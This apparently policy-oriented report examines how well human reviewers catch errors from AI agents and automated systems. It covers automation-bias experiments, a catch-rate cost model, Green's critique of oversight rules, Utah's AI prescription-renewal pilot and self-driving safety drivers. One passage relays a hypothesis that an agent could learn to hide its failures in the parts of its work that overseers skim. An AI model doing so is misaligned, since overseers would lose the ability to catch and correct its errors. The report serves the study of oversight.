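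Experts make these mistakes too. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a report by the European Data Protection Supervisor, which enforces privacy law within EU institutions, describes a study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms while an AI suggested a rating for each. Radiologists at every level of experience were significantly less accurate when the AI's rating was wrong.

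### Why reviewers miss errors

It is hard to keep looking for something that rarely happens. If one request in a thousand is harmful, someone who reviews 100 requests a day will see a harmful one about every ten working days, and on most days will find none, however carefully they read.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published the classic experiment on complacency in 1993. In four half-hour flight-simulation sessions, volunteers simultaneously kept a marker on a target, managed fuel and watched gauges for malfunctions. An automated system handled the malfunctions but missed some, which the volunteers had to catch. The system's reliability stayed constant for some volunteers and kept changing for others. After about 20 minutes, volunteers with the constant system were much worse at catching its failures than those with the changing one. But when volunteers had only the gauges to watch, they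 caught the failures very well with either system.

Competing tasks therefore seem to matter as much as the machine's track record in whether people catch its errors. That is a problem for agents, because people usually delegate a task so they can do something else.

In a 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice doesn't cure it. They also found that training and instructions don't prevent automation bias. If so, a provider that meets the AI Act's duty on automation bias with a warning in the training material will probably achieve little. The EDPS, however, cites research in which people who had experienced the system's failures during training showed less automation bias. Letting approvers watch an agent make mistakes may therefore work better than warning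 them that it can make mistakes.

An approval request also shows the reviewer the machine's answer before they have worked out their own. According to Mitchell and colleagues, people are more likely to agree with an AI's decision when they see it first, which is a form of anchoring bias. This may explain why participants in Sele and Chugunova's forecasting experiment, who saw a filled-in estimate first, often left it unchanged even when it was badly wrong.

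Reviewers can also lose the skills they need. Lisanne Bainbridge made this argument about industrial control rooms in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Automation takes over the routine work through which operators learn how the process behaves and stay in practice, but leaves them the hardest work, which is handling the emergencies that designers couldn't automate.

Bainbridge also wrote, in a passage that the EDPS quotes, that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task." A company installs an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is working. The operator can't follow the computer's calculations in real time and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable.

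A person who approves an agent's work is more likely to catch errors when the work is easier to check than to do. A clerk can compare two bank account numbers in seconds, however quickly the agent drafted the payment. Errors are more likely to get through in a legal argument or a large change to a program, where a proper check can take nearly as long as the work.

### An experiment with HR and banking professionals

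The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house research service, tested whether professionals would correct a biased AI. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports on 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany.

The researchers first had 528 members of the public act as applicants. Each solved as many sums as possible in five minutes. Each also received a loan of 100 units, which grew to 300, and decided how much to repay. The HR professionals then tried to hire applicants who had solved many sums, and the bankers tried to lend to applicants who had repaid a lot. Both groups earned more for better choices. Every professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, after seeing the applicants' age, gender, nationality, education, income and interview score.

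Of the professionals, 460 chose without help, 474 saw recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 saw recommendations from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, an earlier conference paper by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, explains that the researchers told participants which kind of AI they had and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

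Despite the warning, professionals followed the generic AI as often as the fair one. Even when the AI's grades for two applicants were furthest apart, professionals chose the applicant with the better grade only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

Oversight did not remove the AI's bias either. Professionals were less likely to choose Italians when they used the generic AI. Without an AI, professionals favoured women, but the two publications differ on how the generic AI changed this. The conference paper finds that it led professionals to discriminate against women. The detailed analysis in the 2025 report finds that it reduced the overall preference for women and produced a bias against them among male professionals.

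These professionals often overruled the AI, which Gaudeul and colleagues describe as algorithm aversion, not automation bias. But they overruled good and bad advice alike. A reviewer who decides by coin toss stops half of all harmful actions, but also half of the harmless ones. A high *d* is therefore worth little unless *f*, the share of harmless requests the reviewer refuses, is much lower.

The professionals may have had no good way to tell the applicants apart. The table shows how well the applicants they chose did and how well the AI's recommended applicants would have done.

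| Help the professionals had | Repaid on a loan of 100, chosen applicants | Repaid, AI's applicants | Sums solved, chosen applicants | Sums solved, AI's applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 109.1 | – | 59.1 | – |
| Fair AI | 107.2 | 114.9 | 59.9 | 61.2 |
| Generic AI | 109.8 | 119.8 | 59.9 | 64.8 |

Without an AI, professionals did no better than picking applicants at random. Access to an AI didn't improve their choices, and they would have earned more by always following it. The AI's advantage may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers did not test the models on a separate set of applicants. At the German savings bank, however, the advisers' recommendations were about as accurate as the model's.

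The experiment is a limited test of approval. HR staff don't normally predict who will be good at sums, and only a few euros were at stake. In follow-up interviews, 13 participants said they could judge individual cases better than an AI. They also put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and wanted clearer guidance on when to overrule the AI. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination. The results support this conclusion for overseers who get no such guidance and never learn whether their decisions were right.

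### Experiments with agents

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, measured something close to *d* for an everyday assistant. In the study, 113 people who don't work in software supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions. Eleven actions were necessary for the tasks participants had given it, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other seven went beyond those tasks, such as reading private messages and buying a $25 lounge pass.

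People who had to approve every action stopped the seven bad actions 59.6% of the time and let the necessary ones through 94.1% of the time. Unlike the professionals in the hiring and lending experiment, they could clearly tell good from bad. But with a reviewer who had the same rates, the firm using the invoice agent would still lose about $0.64 per payment, assuming that wrongly blocking a good payment costs it the $2 it would have gained.

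The 59.6% probably understates how well these people noticed what the agent was doing. About 88% of them approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight, most likely because they thought it was a good idea. Excluding that call, they stopped 68% of the actions the agent shouldn't have taken. But such actions made up more than a third of the total, and errors are much rarer in most real work, where reviewers have less reason to stay alert. The session also lasted only about 11 minutes, too short for much approval fatigue, yet participants already spent less than eight seconds on each request.

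For another group, an AI model screened the actions first. It let eight through and sent the other ten to the participant, including all seven that went too far. Participants in this group stopped 53.9% of those seven. The difference between the groups could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign that people were more careful when they had fewer requests to answer. Perhaps cutting the requests from eighteen to ten was not enough to make a difference.

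A third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, which deferred the decision until the agent proposed an action. They then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about, and the rules and approvals together stopped only about 40% of excessive actions. Yan recruited some of this group separately instead of assigning them at random, so the comparison with the other groups is weaker.

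In software, whether the reviewer catches an error depends a lot on whether it is visible. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent and recorded their eye movements, heart activity and on-screen actions. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes failed visibly, and sometimes contained a defect that the automatic checks did not catch. Participants readily identified the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects while feeling highly confident.

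In the recordings, some participants missed a silent defect because they ran only generic checks, and some never produced evidence that could have exposed it. Others had the evidence but misread it. A product that records only whether a person opened the code and ran something would count all of them as having reviewed the code.

Better displays may not solve this. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of how people check an agent that operates a computer. People given the usual long log of steps missed small errors that had a large effect on the result. The researchers then built a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People using it found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate. A company that judged the new display by its staff's confidence would think that *d* had risen.

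These studies are all short and controlled, as is most of the experimental research. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that researchers are only beginning to study how people oversee AI in real settings. A developer who will have to repair the damage from a missed error might check more carefully than a study volunteer, or might be too busy to check at all.

### Whether oversight wears down the overseer

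Mitchell and colleagues argue that the problem gets worse over time because using agents erodes the abilities people need to oversee them.

Some studies link sustained use of AI to lost skills, weaker critical thinking and reduced vigilance. One study of essay writing found weaker connectivity between brain regions in people who used a language model. In another study, experienced developers overseeing coding agents took shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests.

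These findings don't establish that approving an agent's actions lowers *d*. The essay writers weren't overseeing anything, and weaker connectivity during a task isn't the same as a lasting loss of ability. The developers may have taken shortcuts from the first day to save time. To test the claim directly, researchers would have to follow the same approvers for months and plant similar errors at the start and the end. Some practitioners told Salerno and colleagues that they had become less careful, which fits the claim but could reflect growing trust in a good product.

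Mitchell and colleagues also infer a possible feedback loop. Developers often train models on human feedback, and a tired overseer tends to approve whatever reads smoothly. If developers count those approvals as successes, training could favour confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. The next overseer would then have even less reason to look closely. An agent that could predict which parts of its work people don't inspect might also learn to keep its failures in those parts.

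The loop is plausible, but it depends on developers training on such approvals without checking them. Mitchell and colleagues note that developers are moving towards feedback from AI models, which would weaken this loop but also remove one way for people to correct a model.

People may adapt to agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply, fairly, that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise while a long plan is under way, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. This doesn't rule out adaptation. Experienced Claude Code users interrupted the agent more often than new users did, so at least some people seem to develop new ways of watching it.

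### The mistaken assumptions behind weak oversight

The EDPS lists twelve assumptions that organisations and lawmakers wrongly make about human oversight. They fall into three groups:

- **The technology:** the system will meet only the conditions its designers planned for, and will hand control to a person when something unusual happens.
- **People working with machines:** automation doesn't influence human judgement; a decision isn't automated if a person supervises it; the supervisor has the authority to decide; a person and a machine work better together; the supervisor has suitable means of overriding the system; explanations improve oversight; and oversight can make up for a system's defects.
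- **The supervisors:** they know what to do, are able to do it, and have intentions that fit the role.

Several of the European Data Protection Supervisor's examples concern people who had the authority to reject automated decisions but little freedom to do so. Poland's employment service used an algorithm to decide how much help each job seeker got. Advisers could override it, but they had heavy workloads and no clear guidelines, and some managers discouraged or banned overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff were supposed to check automated demands for the repayment of welfare benefits. Many staff sent the demands out without a proper review, partly because their targets rewarded volume over accuracy.

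The EDPS drew many of its examples from known failures, so they show how oversight goes wrong but not how often. Some of the assumptions are also true under some conditions. In an experiment with 220 clinicians, incorrect treatment recommendations did more damage when they came with simple, easily understood explanations. But the EDPS also cites research in which explanations reduced overreliance when the task was hard, the explanation was simple and people had something to gain from being right.

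The EDPS also cites an audit that found Spanish police followed an algorithm's assessments of domestic violence risk in 95% of cases. Like the 93% acceptance rate for Claude Code's prompts, that figure alone can't show whether the reviewers were careless.

### What makes review work better

Review helps in some settings. Yan's participants stopped more than half of the excessive actions, all of which would have gone ahead without review. The programmers found the visible failures, and the volunteers in the 1993 experiment caught the automation's mistakes when monitoring it was their only task. These results suggest showing reviewers the danger in each request and giving them enough uninterrupted time to read it.

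Asking for approval only when something is at stake can also help people notice problems, as it did in the group-chat experiment by Zhang and colleagues. Yan found no such benefit from fewer requests, but Yan's participants still had to answer ten requests in a few minutes, three of which were harmless.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), recommends a maximum workload for each reviewer to protect reviewers' time. When requests exceed it, the system should slow down, pause less important agents or bring in more reviewers. The report doesn't test this recommendation. The limit would also directly hinder adoption, because a company couldn't add agents without adding reviewers.

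A reviewer can avoid anchoring by reaching a judgement before seeing the machine's. The EDPS says this can reduce automation bias, and that some clinics encourage radiologists to work this way. But the reviewer then has to do most of the job. If a clerk who costs $50 an hour took three minutes to work out each payment from the invoice, the review would cost $2.50 per payment, more than the $2 the invoice agent saves. A firm could afford this only for large payments or a sample.

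Such methods may also be unpopular. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge early evidence that people dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance, so a product that makes users think harder could lose them to a less demanding competitor.

Reviewers need the authority to refuse and no reason to avoid using it. Mitchell and colleagues recommend an overseer who does not benefit when the output is approved. Most current agents are not set up this way, because the person who approves the action also wants the task finished.

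A second reviewer helps less when both reviewers tend to miss the same errors. If two reviewers each independently stop 60% of harmful actions, together they should stop 84%. But suppose, with invented numbers, that half of the errors are visible and half are silent, and that each reviewer catches 95% of the visible ones and 25% of the silent ones. One reviewer still stops 60% overall, but two stop only 72%. The EDPS suggests having the two people judge separately, which at least keeps the first opinion from influencing the second. Parasuraman and Manzey found that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals.

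Planting errors can keep reviewers alert and measure how many errors they catch. Airport security systems insert images of fictional threats into X-ray scans at unpredictable moments, then immediately tell screeners whether they caught them. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) recommends this method for overseeing automated decisions but gives no trial figures. A company could plant errors in an agent's requests in the same way, as long as approving a fake request had no effect.

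A company can measure *d* much faster by planting errors. If the true rate is around 80%, it needs about 62 errors to estimate the rate to within ten percentage points. If it plants one error among each day's 100 requests, that takes 62 working days. If it waited for real errors, at a rate of one in a thousand requests, it would need about two and a half years, and it would have to find every error the reviewers missed.

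### What the catch rate depends on

To stop a harmful action, a reviewer has to examine the request, recognise the harm and then refuse. Let *e* be the chance that they properly examine a harmful request, *k* the chance that they recognise the harm if they do, and *r* the chance that they refuse once they have recognised it. Then

*d* = *e* × *k* × *r*.

If all three are 90%, *d* is about 73%, just enough for the invoice agent. If any one of them falls to 80%, *d* drops to about 65% and the firm loses money.

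Rare errors, competing tasks and heavy workloads lower *e*. Silent defects, missing information, lost skills and anchoring lower *k*. Targets and managers who punish delay lower *r*. A company has to know which of the three is low before it can raise it. Reid and colleagues suggest comparing what reviewers catch under their normal workload with what they catch with ample time and resources. If they do much better with more time, the workload is the problem. If they do just as badly, extra time won't help, because *d* can never be higher than *k*.

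The catch rate also depends on the agent. As an agent improves, it makes fewer errors, which lowers *e*, but the remaining errors may be harder to see, which would lower *k*. Suppose a new model cuts the share of bad payments from 1% to 0.1%, but the clerk's catch rate falls from 80% to 20%. The share of payments that are bad and get through then falls from 0.2% to 0.08%, so the firm's losses from bad payments fall by only 60%, even though the agent makes 90% fewer errors.

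## Whether sign-off permits riskier deployment

An organisation may adopt a system it would otherwise have refused because a person reviews its output, even if that person misses most errors. Green (2022) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that oversight rules lead governments to make this mistake. Green wrote about algorithms that advise officials, not AI agents, but the argument applies to any system whose output a person has to approve.

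### Green's argument

Green collected 41 documents on human oversight of government algorithms, including laws, bills, official guidance, court rulings and vendor manuals. Green defines oversight as a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular decision, which is close to sign-off. Twenty of the documents restrict "solely" automated decisions, fourteen stress that officials must have discretion to depart from the algorithm, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. Green looked for recent and prominent policies rather than a random sample, so these numbers don't show how common each approach is.

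The argument has three steps:

1. People can't reliably do the overseeing that the policies ask of them.
2. The policies nonetheless make the algorithms acceptable to officials, courts and the public.
3. So governments adopt flawed algorithms that they would otherwise have refused.

Experiments on reviewers' accuracy partly support the claim that people can't do the job, although reviewers do stop some errors. Green argues that each kind of policy fails differently. An agency can get around a ban on "solely" automated decisions by having somebody click "approve". Officials with real discretion often use it badly. In several parts of the United States, for example, judges frequently overrule algorithms that recommend releasing defendants before trial, which leads to more detention. None of the documents that call for "meaningful" input defines it precisely, although European and British data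 protection authorities warn that a decision may count as automated if reviewers agree with the algorithm too often. Green replies that if officials have to overrule an algorithm regularly, they should improve it or stop using it.

Green's main example of oversight making an algorithm acceptable is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court case about COMPAS, software that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. The court worried that COMPAS made errors, was biased and might deny defendants due process. It still let judges consult the scores in sentencing, as long as they used their own discretion and received a list of warnings with each score. Judicial discretion relieved the court's worries but did not make COMPAS more accurate. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points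 out that a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so one that never does is useless.

The public may react as the court did. In a survey experiment on government decisions, Waldman and Martin (2022) found that people considered algorithmic decisions more legitimate with a human in the loop, even when significant errors were likely. The German savings bank's customers also followed advice more closely when a banker had worked on it, although the banker added nothing measurable to its accuracy. Neither experiment examined whether an organisation should adopt the system, so they support Green's second step but not the third.

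Green also has an objection that doesn't depend on how many errors reviewers catch. Many critics of police facial recognition object to the surveillance itself, which accurate matches would make more effective. A reviewer who caught every error wouldn't resolve that objection, and would make the system harder to oppose. People who think the surveillance is justified won't be persuaded, but the objection explains why better reviewers wouldn't satisfy every critic.

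Whether human oversight can justify using a flawed system depends on *d*, the share of harmful actions that reviewers stop. Green writes that if the Wisconsin court would not allow COMPAS without human oversight, there is little evidence for allowing it with oversight. That may be true of COMPAS, but it goes too far as a general rule. The invoice agent in the decision model loses money on its own but makes money with a reviewer who stops 80% of the bad payments.

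### Mistaken confidence in the decision model

A firm that believes *d* is 0.8 expects to gain $0.50 on each payment the invoice agent makes, so it uses the agent. If *d* is really 0.3, the total cost per payment is

0.50 + 0.01 × (1 − 0.3) × 500 = $4.

The agent saves only $2 per payment, so the firm loses $2 each time. If the firm had known this, it would have refused the agent and lost nothing.

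The firm could also have used the agent with no review. It would then have lost $3 per payment, because the expected loss from errors is $5. Sign-off therefore leaves the firm $2 per payment worse off than refusal but $1 better off than unchecked use.

Let *z* be the chance that the organisation would have used the agent unchecked if sign-off had not been available. Sign-off then reduces the average loss if

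*V* − *C* − *q*(1 − *d*)*L* > *z*(*V* − *qL*).

With the invoice agent's numbers, this means that *z* must be greater than (3.5 − 5*d*)/3.

| True share of bad payments stopped | Result per payment with sign-off | When sign-off is better than not having it |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | gain of $0.50 | always |
| 60% | loss of $0.50 | if the chance of unchecked use is above 17% |
| 30% | loss of $2.00 | if the chance of unchecked use is above 67% |
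| 0% | loss of $3.50 | never |

The 60% row is close to the catch rate in Yan's experiment with an everyday assistant. A reviewer with that catch rate is worth having if there was at least a one-in-five chance that the organisation would have gone ahead without a reviewer.

A firm that bears its own losses and knows the error rate would never use this agent unchecked, so for such a firm *z* is close to zero and mistaken confidence in reviewers only does harm. A welfare agency might well use the agent unchecked if claimants bear the losses from its mistakes. Green's argument is therefore strongest where a law, a court or public opposition would otherwise have stopped the agency.

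Firms can also discover their mistake. A firm that makes 1,000 payments a month and believes *d* is 0.8 expects two bad payments to get past the reviewer each month. If *d* is 0.3, about seven will. If *d* were 0.8, seven or more would get past in fewer than one month in 200, so the firm should soon realise that something is wrong. A government agency may take much longer because, as Green notes, many people harmed by an automated decision lack the knowledge or means to ask for a review.

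### Refusal or no check at all?

Green's third step assumes that governments would have refused flawed algorithms if human oversight hadn't reassured them. Some governments do refuse, such as the several American jurisdictions that have banned police use of facial recognition. Washington State instead lets agencies use it in certain cases, provided that high-impact decisions receive "meaningful human review". Human review may have been the compromise that prevented a ban there, but Washington's legislators might also have allowed the technology without requiring review.

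Detroit is a clearer case. Its police chief admitted that the department's facial recognition system was wrong 96% of the time. No police force could defend arresting people automatically on matches like that, so the system was usable only because investigators were expected to check them. Careful investigators might still get useful leads from a system that is right 4% of the time, but Detroit's police arrested a man based solely on a match that was clearly wrong.

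Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency let software accuse people of benefit fraud without any human review. The state later found that about 85% of some 40,000 such accusations were wrong. Where staff had played some part, about 44% of roughly 22,600 accusations were wrong. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap doesn't measure how much the staff helped. Still, requiring human review would probably have spared some people a false accusation, though staff who were involved let thousands of others through.

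Some of Green's evidence also counts against the third step. Green observes that in courts and child welfare a person usually makes the final decision already, so laws against "solely" automated decisions have no effect there. A law with no effect can't have caused anyone to adopt an algorithm. *Loomis* is better evidence for that step, because the court made its permission to use COMPAS conditional on judges' discretion. It might have barred COMPAS if it had considered their discretion worthless.

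Sign-off seems to let some flawed systems into use, but nobody has measured how often. A researcher could compare agencies in places that adopted oversight rules with agencies in similar places that didn't, counting refusals and unsupervised deployments as well as supervised ones.

### Green's remedy

Green would replace reliance on individual overseers with institutional review before adoption. An agency that wanted to use an algorithm for high-stakes decisions would first have to justify it in writing. Some uses, such as police facial recognition, would be off limits however accurate the algorithm was. For the rest, the agency would consider how much the decision depends on human discretion and how trustworthy the algorithm is:

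- If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, the algorithm can do most of the work.
- If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone.
- In the mixed cases, people should decide by default, and the agency may bring in the algorithm only if tests show that it improves their decisions.

If the agency planned to have people oversee the algorithm, it would also need evidence that they could. Green suggests testing this oversight first with members of the public, which is quick and cheap, and then with the officials who would do the job. The agency would publish its case, and the public or an elected body would have to approve it. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already does something similar for surveillance technology, which city departments can't use until the City Council has discussed their plans in public and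 approved them.

Green would make an organisation measure the model's *d* before relying on it, which would prevent the $2 loss in the example above. But human decision-makers face no such test, and Green accepts that there is evidence that algorithms predict some outcomes more accurately and fairly than public servants do, so leaving decisions to people by default can also cause harm. The process would also slow adoption much more than sign-off does. That seems reasonable for sentencing, but it would be excessive for an agent that files receipts.

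### Utah's prescription renewals

Another approach is to require sign-off at first and remove it once the agent has a good enough record. Utah is trying this with an AI system that renews existing prescriptions. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can waive state rules for a company during a trial, signed an agreement with the company, Doctronic, in October 2025. The pilot launched in January 2026.

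A patient proves their identity and photographs the label of their medicine. The system checks the prescription against a national database, asks about side effects, other medicines and recent changes in health, and either sends a renewal to the pharmacy or passes the case to a physician. It can't prescribe controlled substances, start new treatments or change existing ones. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) provides for three phases:

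| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

The pilot began with 192 drugs, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). Phase one averages 1.3 patients per drug, and common drugs will account for most patients, so the system could reach phase two untested on many of the other drugs. The agreement requires Doctronic to measure how often the system approves renewals and how often physicians agree with it, but sets no minimum for either rate.

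In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) sent the state their objections and asked it to suspend the pilot. They added that the board had heard about the agreement only after it was made. The state refused. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) argues that a licensed physician was reviewing every refill, so the program was "already operating safely at the standard of care".

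Officials used sign-off to defend a system against critics while planning to remove the sign-off, which is close to what Green describes. Utah's defence was accurate for phase one, when a physician had to approve each renewal, but it can't justify the later phases. The American College of Physicians (ACP) objected to those later phases, arguing that a high rate of agreement with physicians doesn't by itself establish that the system is safe to use without their prior approval.

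Existing law lets only licensed professionals prescribe, so without the pilot, patients would have had to get renewals in the usual way, not from an unchecked AI. Doctronic argues that the usual way has its own dangers, because people who can't get a timely refill may stop taking their medicine. It is still unclear whether the pilot reduces that harm. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported about three months after the launch that the state had no robust evidence of benefits yet and had received no reports of serious safety incidents.

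Perrone (2026), in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, reports that Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks Utah should have demanded data on refills before the launch, not afterwards. Green's remedy would have required the same. Utah did ask several medical professionals to review the plan first, and adopted many of their suggestions, but a review like that doesn't test how well physicians catch the system's mistakes.

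Approval of one system has quickly led to approval of others. Utah also lets Legion Health renew some psychiatric medicines, again with special checks on the first 250 requests. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that by October 2026 two more companies, Nolla and August AI, had pilots, and the health systems Intermountain and University of Utah Health had signed on. The State of Utah's slides for the medical board, *Healthcare AI*, mention about 40 further proposals. Michelle Mello, a health law scholar quoted in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, considers most of the drugs in Doctronic's pilot low-risk but warns of "scope creep", in which one approval soon leads to a much larger role for AI than first intended.

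### What Utah's results measure

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the results of the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, before accepting the other 9%. They thought 31% of the cases passed to them hadn't needed a physician. So out of 100 requests, physicians would question six or seven of the recommended renewals and consider about nine of the referrals unnecessary.

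A second physician then looked at the renewals that the first had questioned. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, at least one of the two physicians accepted the renewal in 97% of cases. This method could only raise the agreement rate, because the second physician did not review the renewals that the first had accepted, some of which might have drawn new objections.

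Physicians also agree with the system as often as they agree with each other, according to the state's slides. That is encouraging, but two physicians can miss the same problem, especially if they read the same file. In this pilot, they judged each renewal on the information the system had gathered. Alan Smith, a family physician who heads the medical board, points out that blood thinners become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. If the system didn't gather information about the ulcer, the physician reading its notes probably wouldn't know about it.

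The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, although the state has started an independent review. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals now that physicians have found it too cautious. That could help patients, but the tuned system would be less cautious than the one that received the 91%.

Seven months after launch, the pilot was still in phase one. Either fewer than 250 patients had used it, or the state had kept full review longer than the agreement required. In July, Doctronic expected to move to fully automated refills soon.

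### Safety drivers in California

California takes a similar approach to removing the human driver from self-driving cars. Its Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, who can take over at any moment, testing without a driver, and deployment to the public. Companies that test cars must report each year how often the self-driving system disengaged, including when the safety driver took control.

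These reports are a poor measure of how the cars would do alone. A company can lower its count by choosing easier roads or by telling its drivers to intervene less. A takeover also does not mean the car would have crashed, since a nervous driver may act when there is no danger.

Waymo, which runs self-driving taxis, dealt with this by simulating what would have happened if its safety drivers hadn't taken over. In 2020 it published results for about six million miles of driving in Arizona, nearly all with a safety driver. The cars had 18 actual contacts with other vehicles, people or objects, and the simulations predicted 29 more. Counting only the actual contacts would have made the software look more than twice as safe as it was. Most of the contacts were minor, and the predictions depend on assumptions about how other road users would have reacted.

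### What evidence should allow removal

As Waymo's results illustrate, an organisation with excellent reviewers will have few incidents and may wrongly conclude that it no longer needs the reviewers. If they stop 80% of harmful actions, removing them makes harm five times as common.

Counting the actions that reviewers refuse has the opposite weakness, because it leaves out the harmful actions they miss. An organisation can correct for this by planting errors and measuring how many the reviewers catch. Suppose reviewers stop 60 harmful actions out of 10,000 and catch 60% of the planted errors. If real errors are about as hard to spot as planted ones, the agent probably attempted around 100 harmful actions, of which about 40 got through. Removing sign-off would raise the number that get through from about 40 to about 100.

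In Utah, the equivalent would be testers posing as patients. A tester could request a renewal for a blood thinner and mention an ulcer only if asked. This would test whether the system asks the right questions and whether the physician notices a dangerous answer in the notes. The pharmacy would have to know not to fill the prescription.

The sample must also be large enough. If reviewers who miss nothing find no harmful action in *n* attempts, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. An agent that harms none of 250 patients could therefore still have a true rate of one in 83, and one that harms none of the 1,250 patients in phases one and two could have a rate of about one in 400. The invoice agent no longer needs sign-off once its errors are rarer than one in 800. Showing this would take about 2,400 payments in which reviewers find no error, or 3,000 if they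 catch only 80% of errors.

Phase two of Utah's pilot is well designed in this respect, because physicians still review every decision after the system has acted alone. They may also reach a patient before a mistake does much damage. Phase three would provide much less information. If the system handled 1,000 renewals a month and harmed one patient in 1,000, and physicians checked 5% of its work, they would review a harmful renewal about once every 20 months.

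Regulators should choose the acceptable error rate before they see the results, or they will be tempted to accept whatever rate the company achieves. They should also set it separately for groups of drugs or actions, since a thousand safe renewals of an allergy medicine are little evidence of how safely the system would renew blood thinners. A major change to the model should restart the count, which would burden companies that update their models every few months.

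Regulators also need to be able to reinstate human supervision. In October 2023, a driverless car run by the company Cruise struck a pedestrian in San Francisco whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. A safety driver would probably have stopped the car, so tests with safety drivers might never have revealed the fault. Three weeks later, California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment but let it keep its permit to test with a safety driver. One reason the state gave for the suspension was that Cruise had misrepresented safety information.

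## Who is liable after a person has approved

A person who supervises or approves an automated system may have to bear the consequences when it fails. According to the liability shield account, companies want sign-off partly for this reason. To judge whether sign-off protects a company, it helps to separate whom people blame, who is legally liable and who pays.

Suppose an agent drafts a $20,000 payment to a fraudster instead of a supplier, and a clerk approves it. The manager may blame the clerk, but the clerk's approval doesn't reduce the company's debt to the supplier, who can still sue for the $20,000. If the company has fraud insurance, the insurer may pay. If the company goes bankrupt before paying, the supplier may never get the money.

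### The moral crumple zone

The term "moral crumple zone" comes from a 2019 paper by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish. A car's crumple zone protects the people inside, whereas a moral crumple zone protects an automated system, and the company behind it, by putting the blame on the nearest human, even one with little control over the system.

People who work with AI systems may be blamed whatever they decide. Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* gives the example of social workers who use predictive algorithms in child welfare. They are blamed for ignoring the data if they overrule the algorithm and a tragedy follows, but they are also blamed if they follow it and it discriminates.

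But some people who take the blame for a machine's mistake had plenty of control. In *Mata v. Avianca*, discussed in *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026), lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. The lawyers could have looked the decisions up, and they kept defending the citations after others questioned whether the decisions existed. The court found that the lawyers had abandoned their role as gatekeepers, which seems fair. A clerk has less control if the approval request left out the information needed to spot the error, or if the workload allowed only four seconds to read the request.

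### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Volvo that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road away from a crosswalk. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

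The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her at different moments as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist, and never correctly predicted her path. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was imminent but still didn't brake, because Uber had designed it to brake in an emergency only if that would prevent the crash altogether. Otherwise, it relied on the operator.

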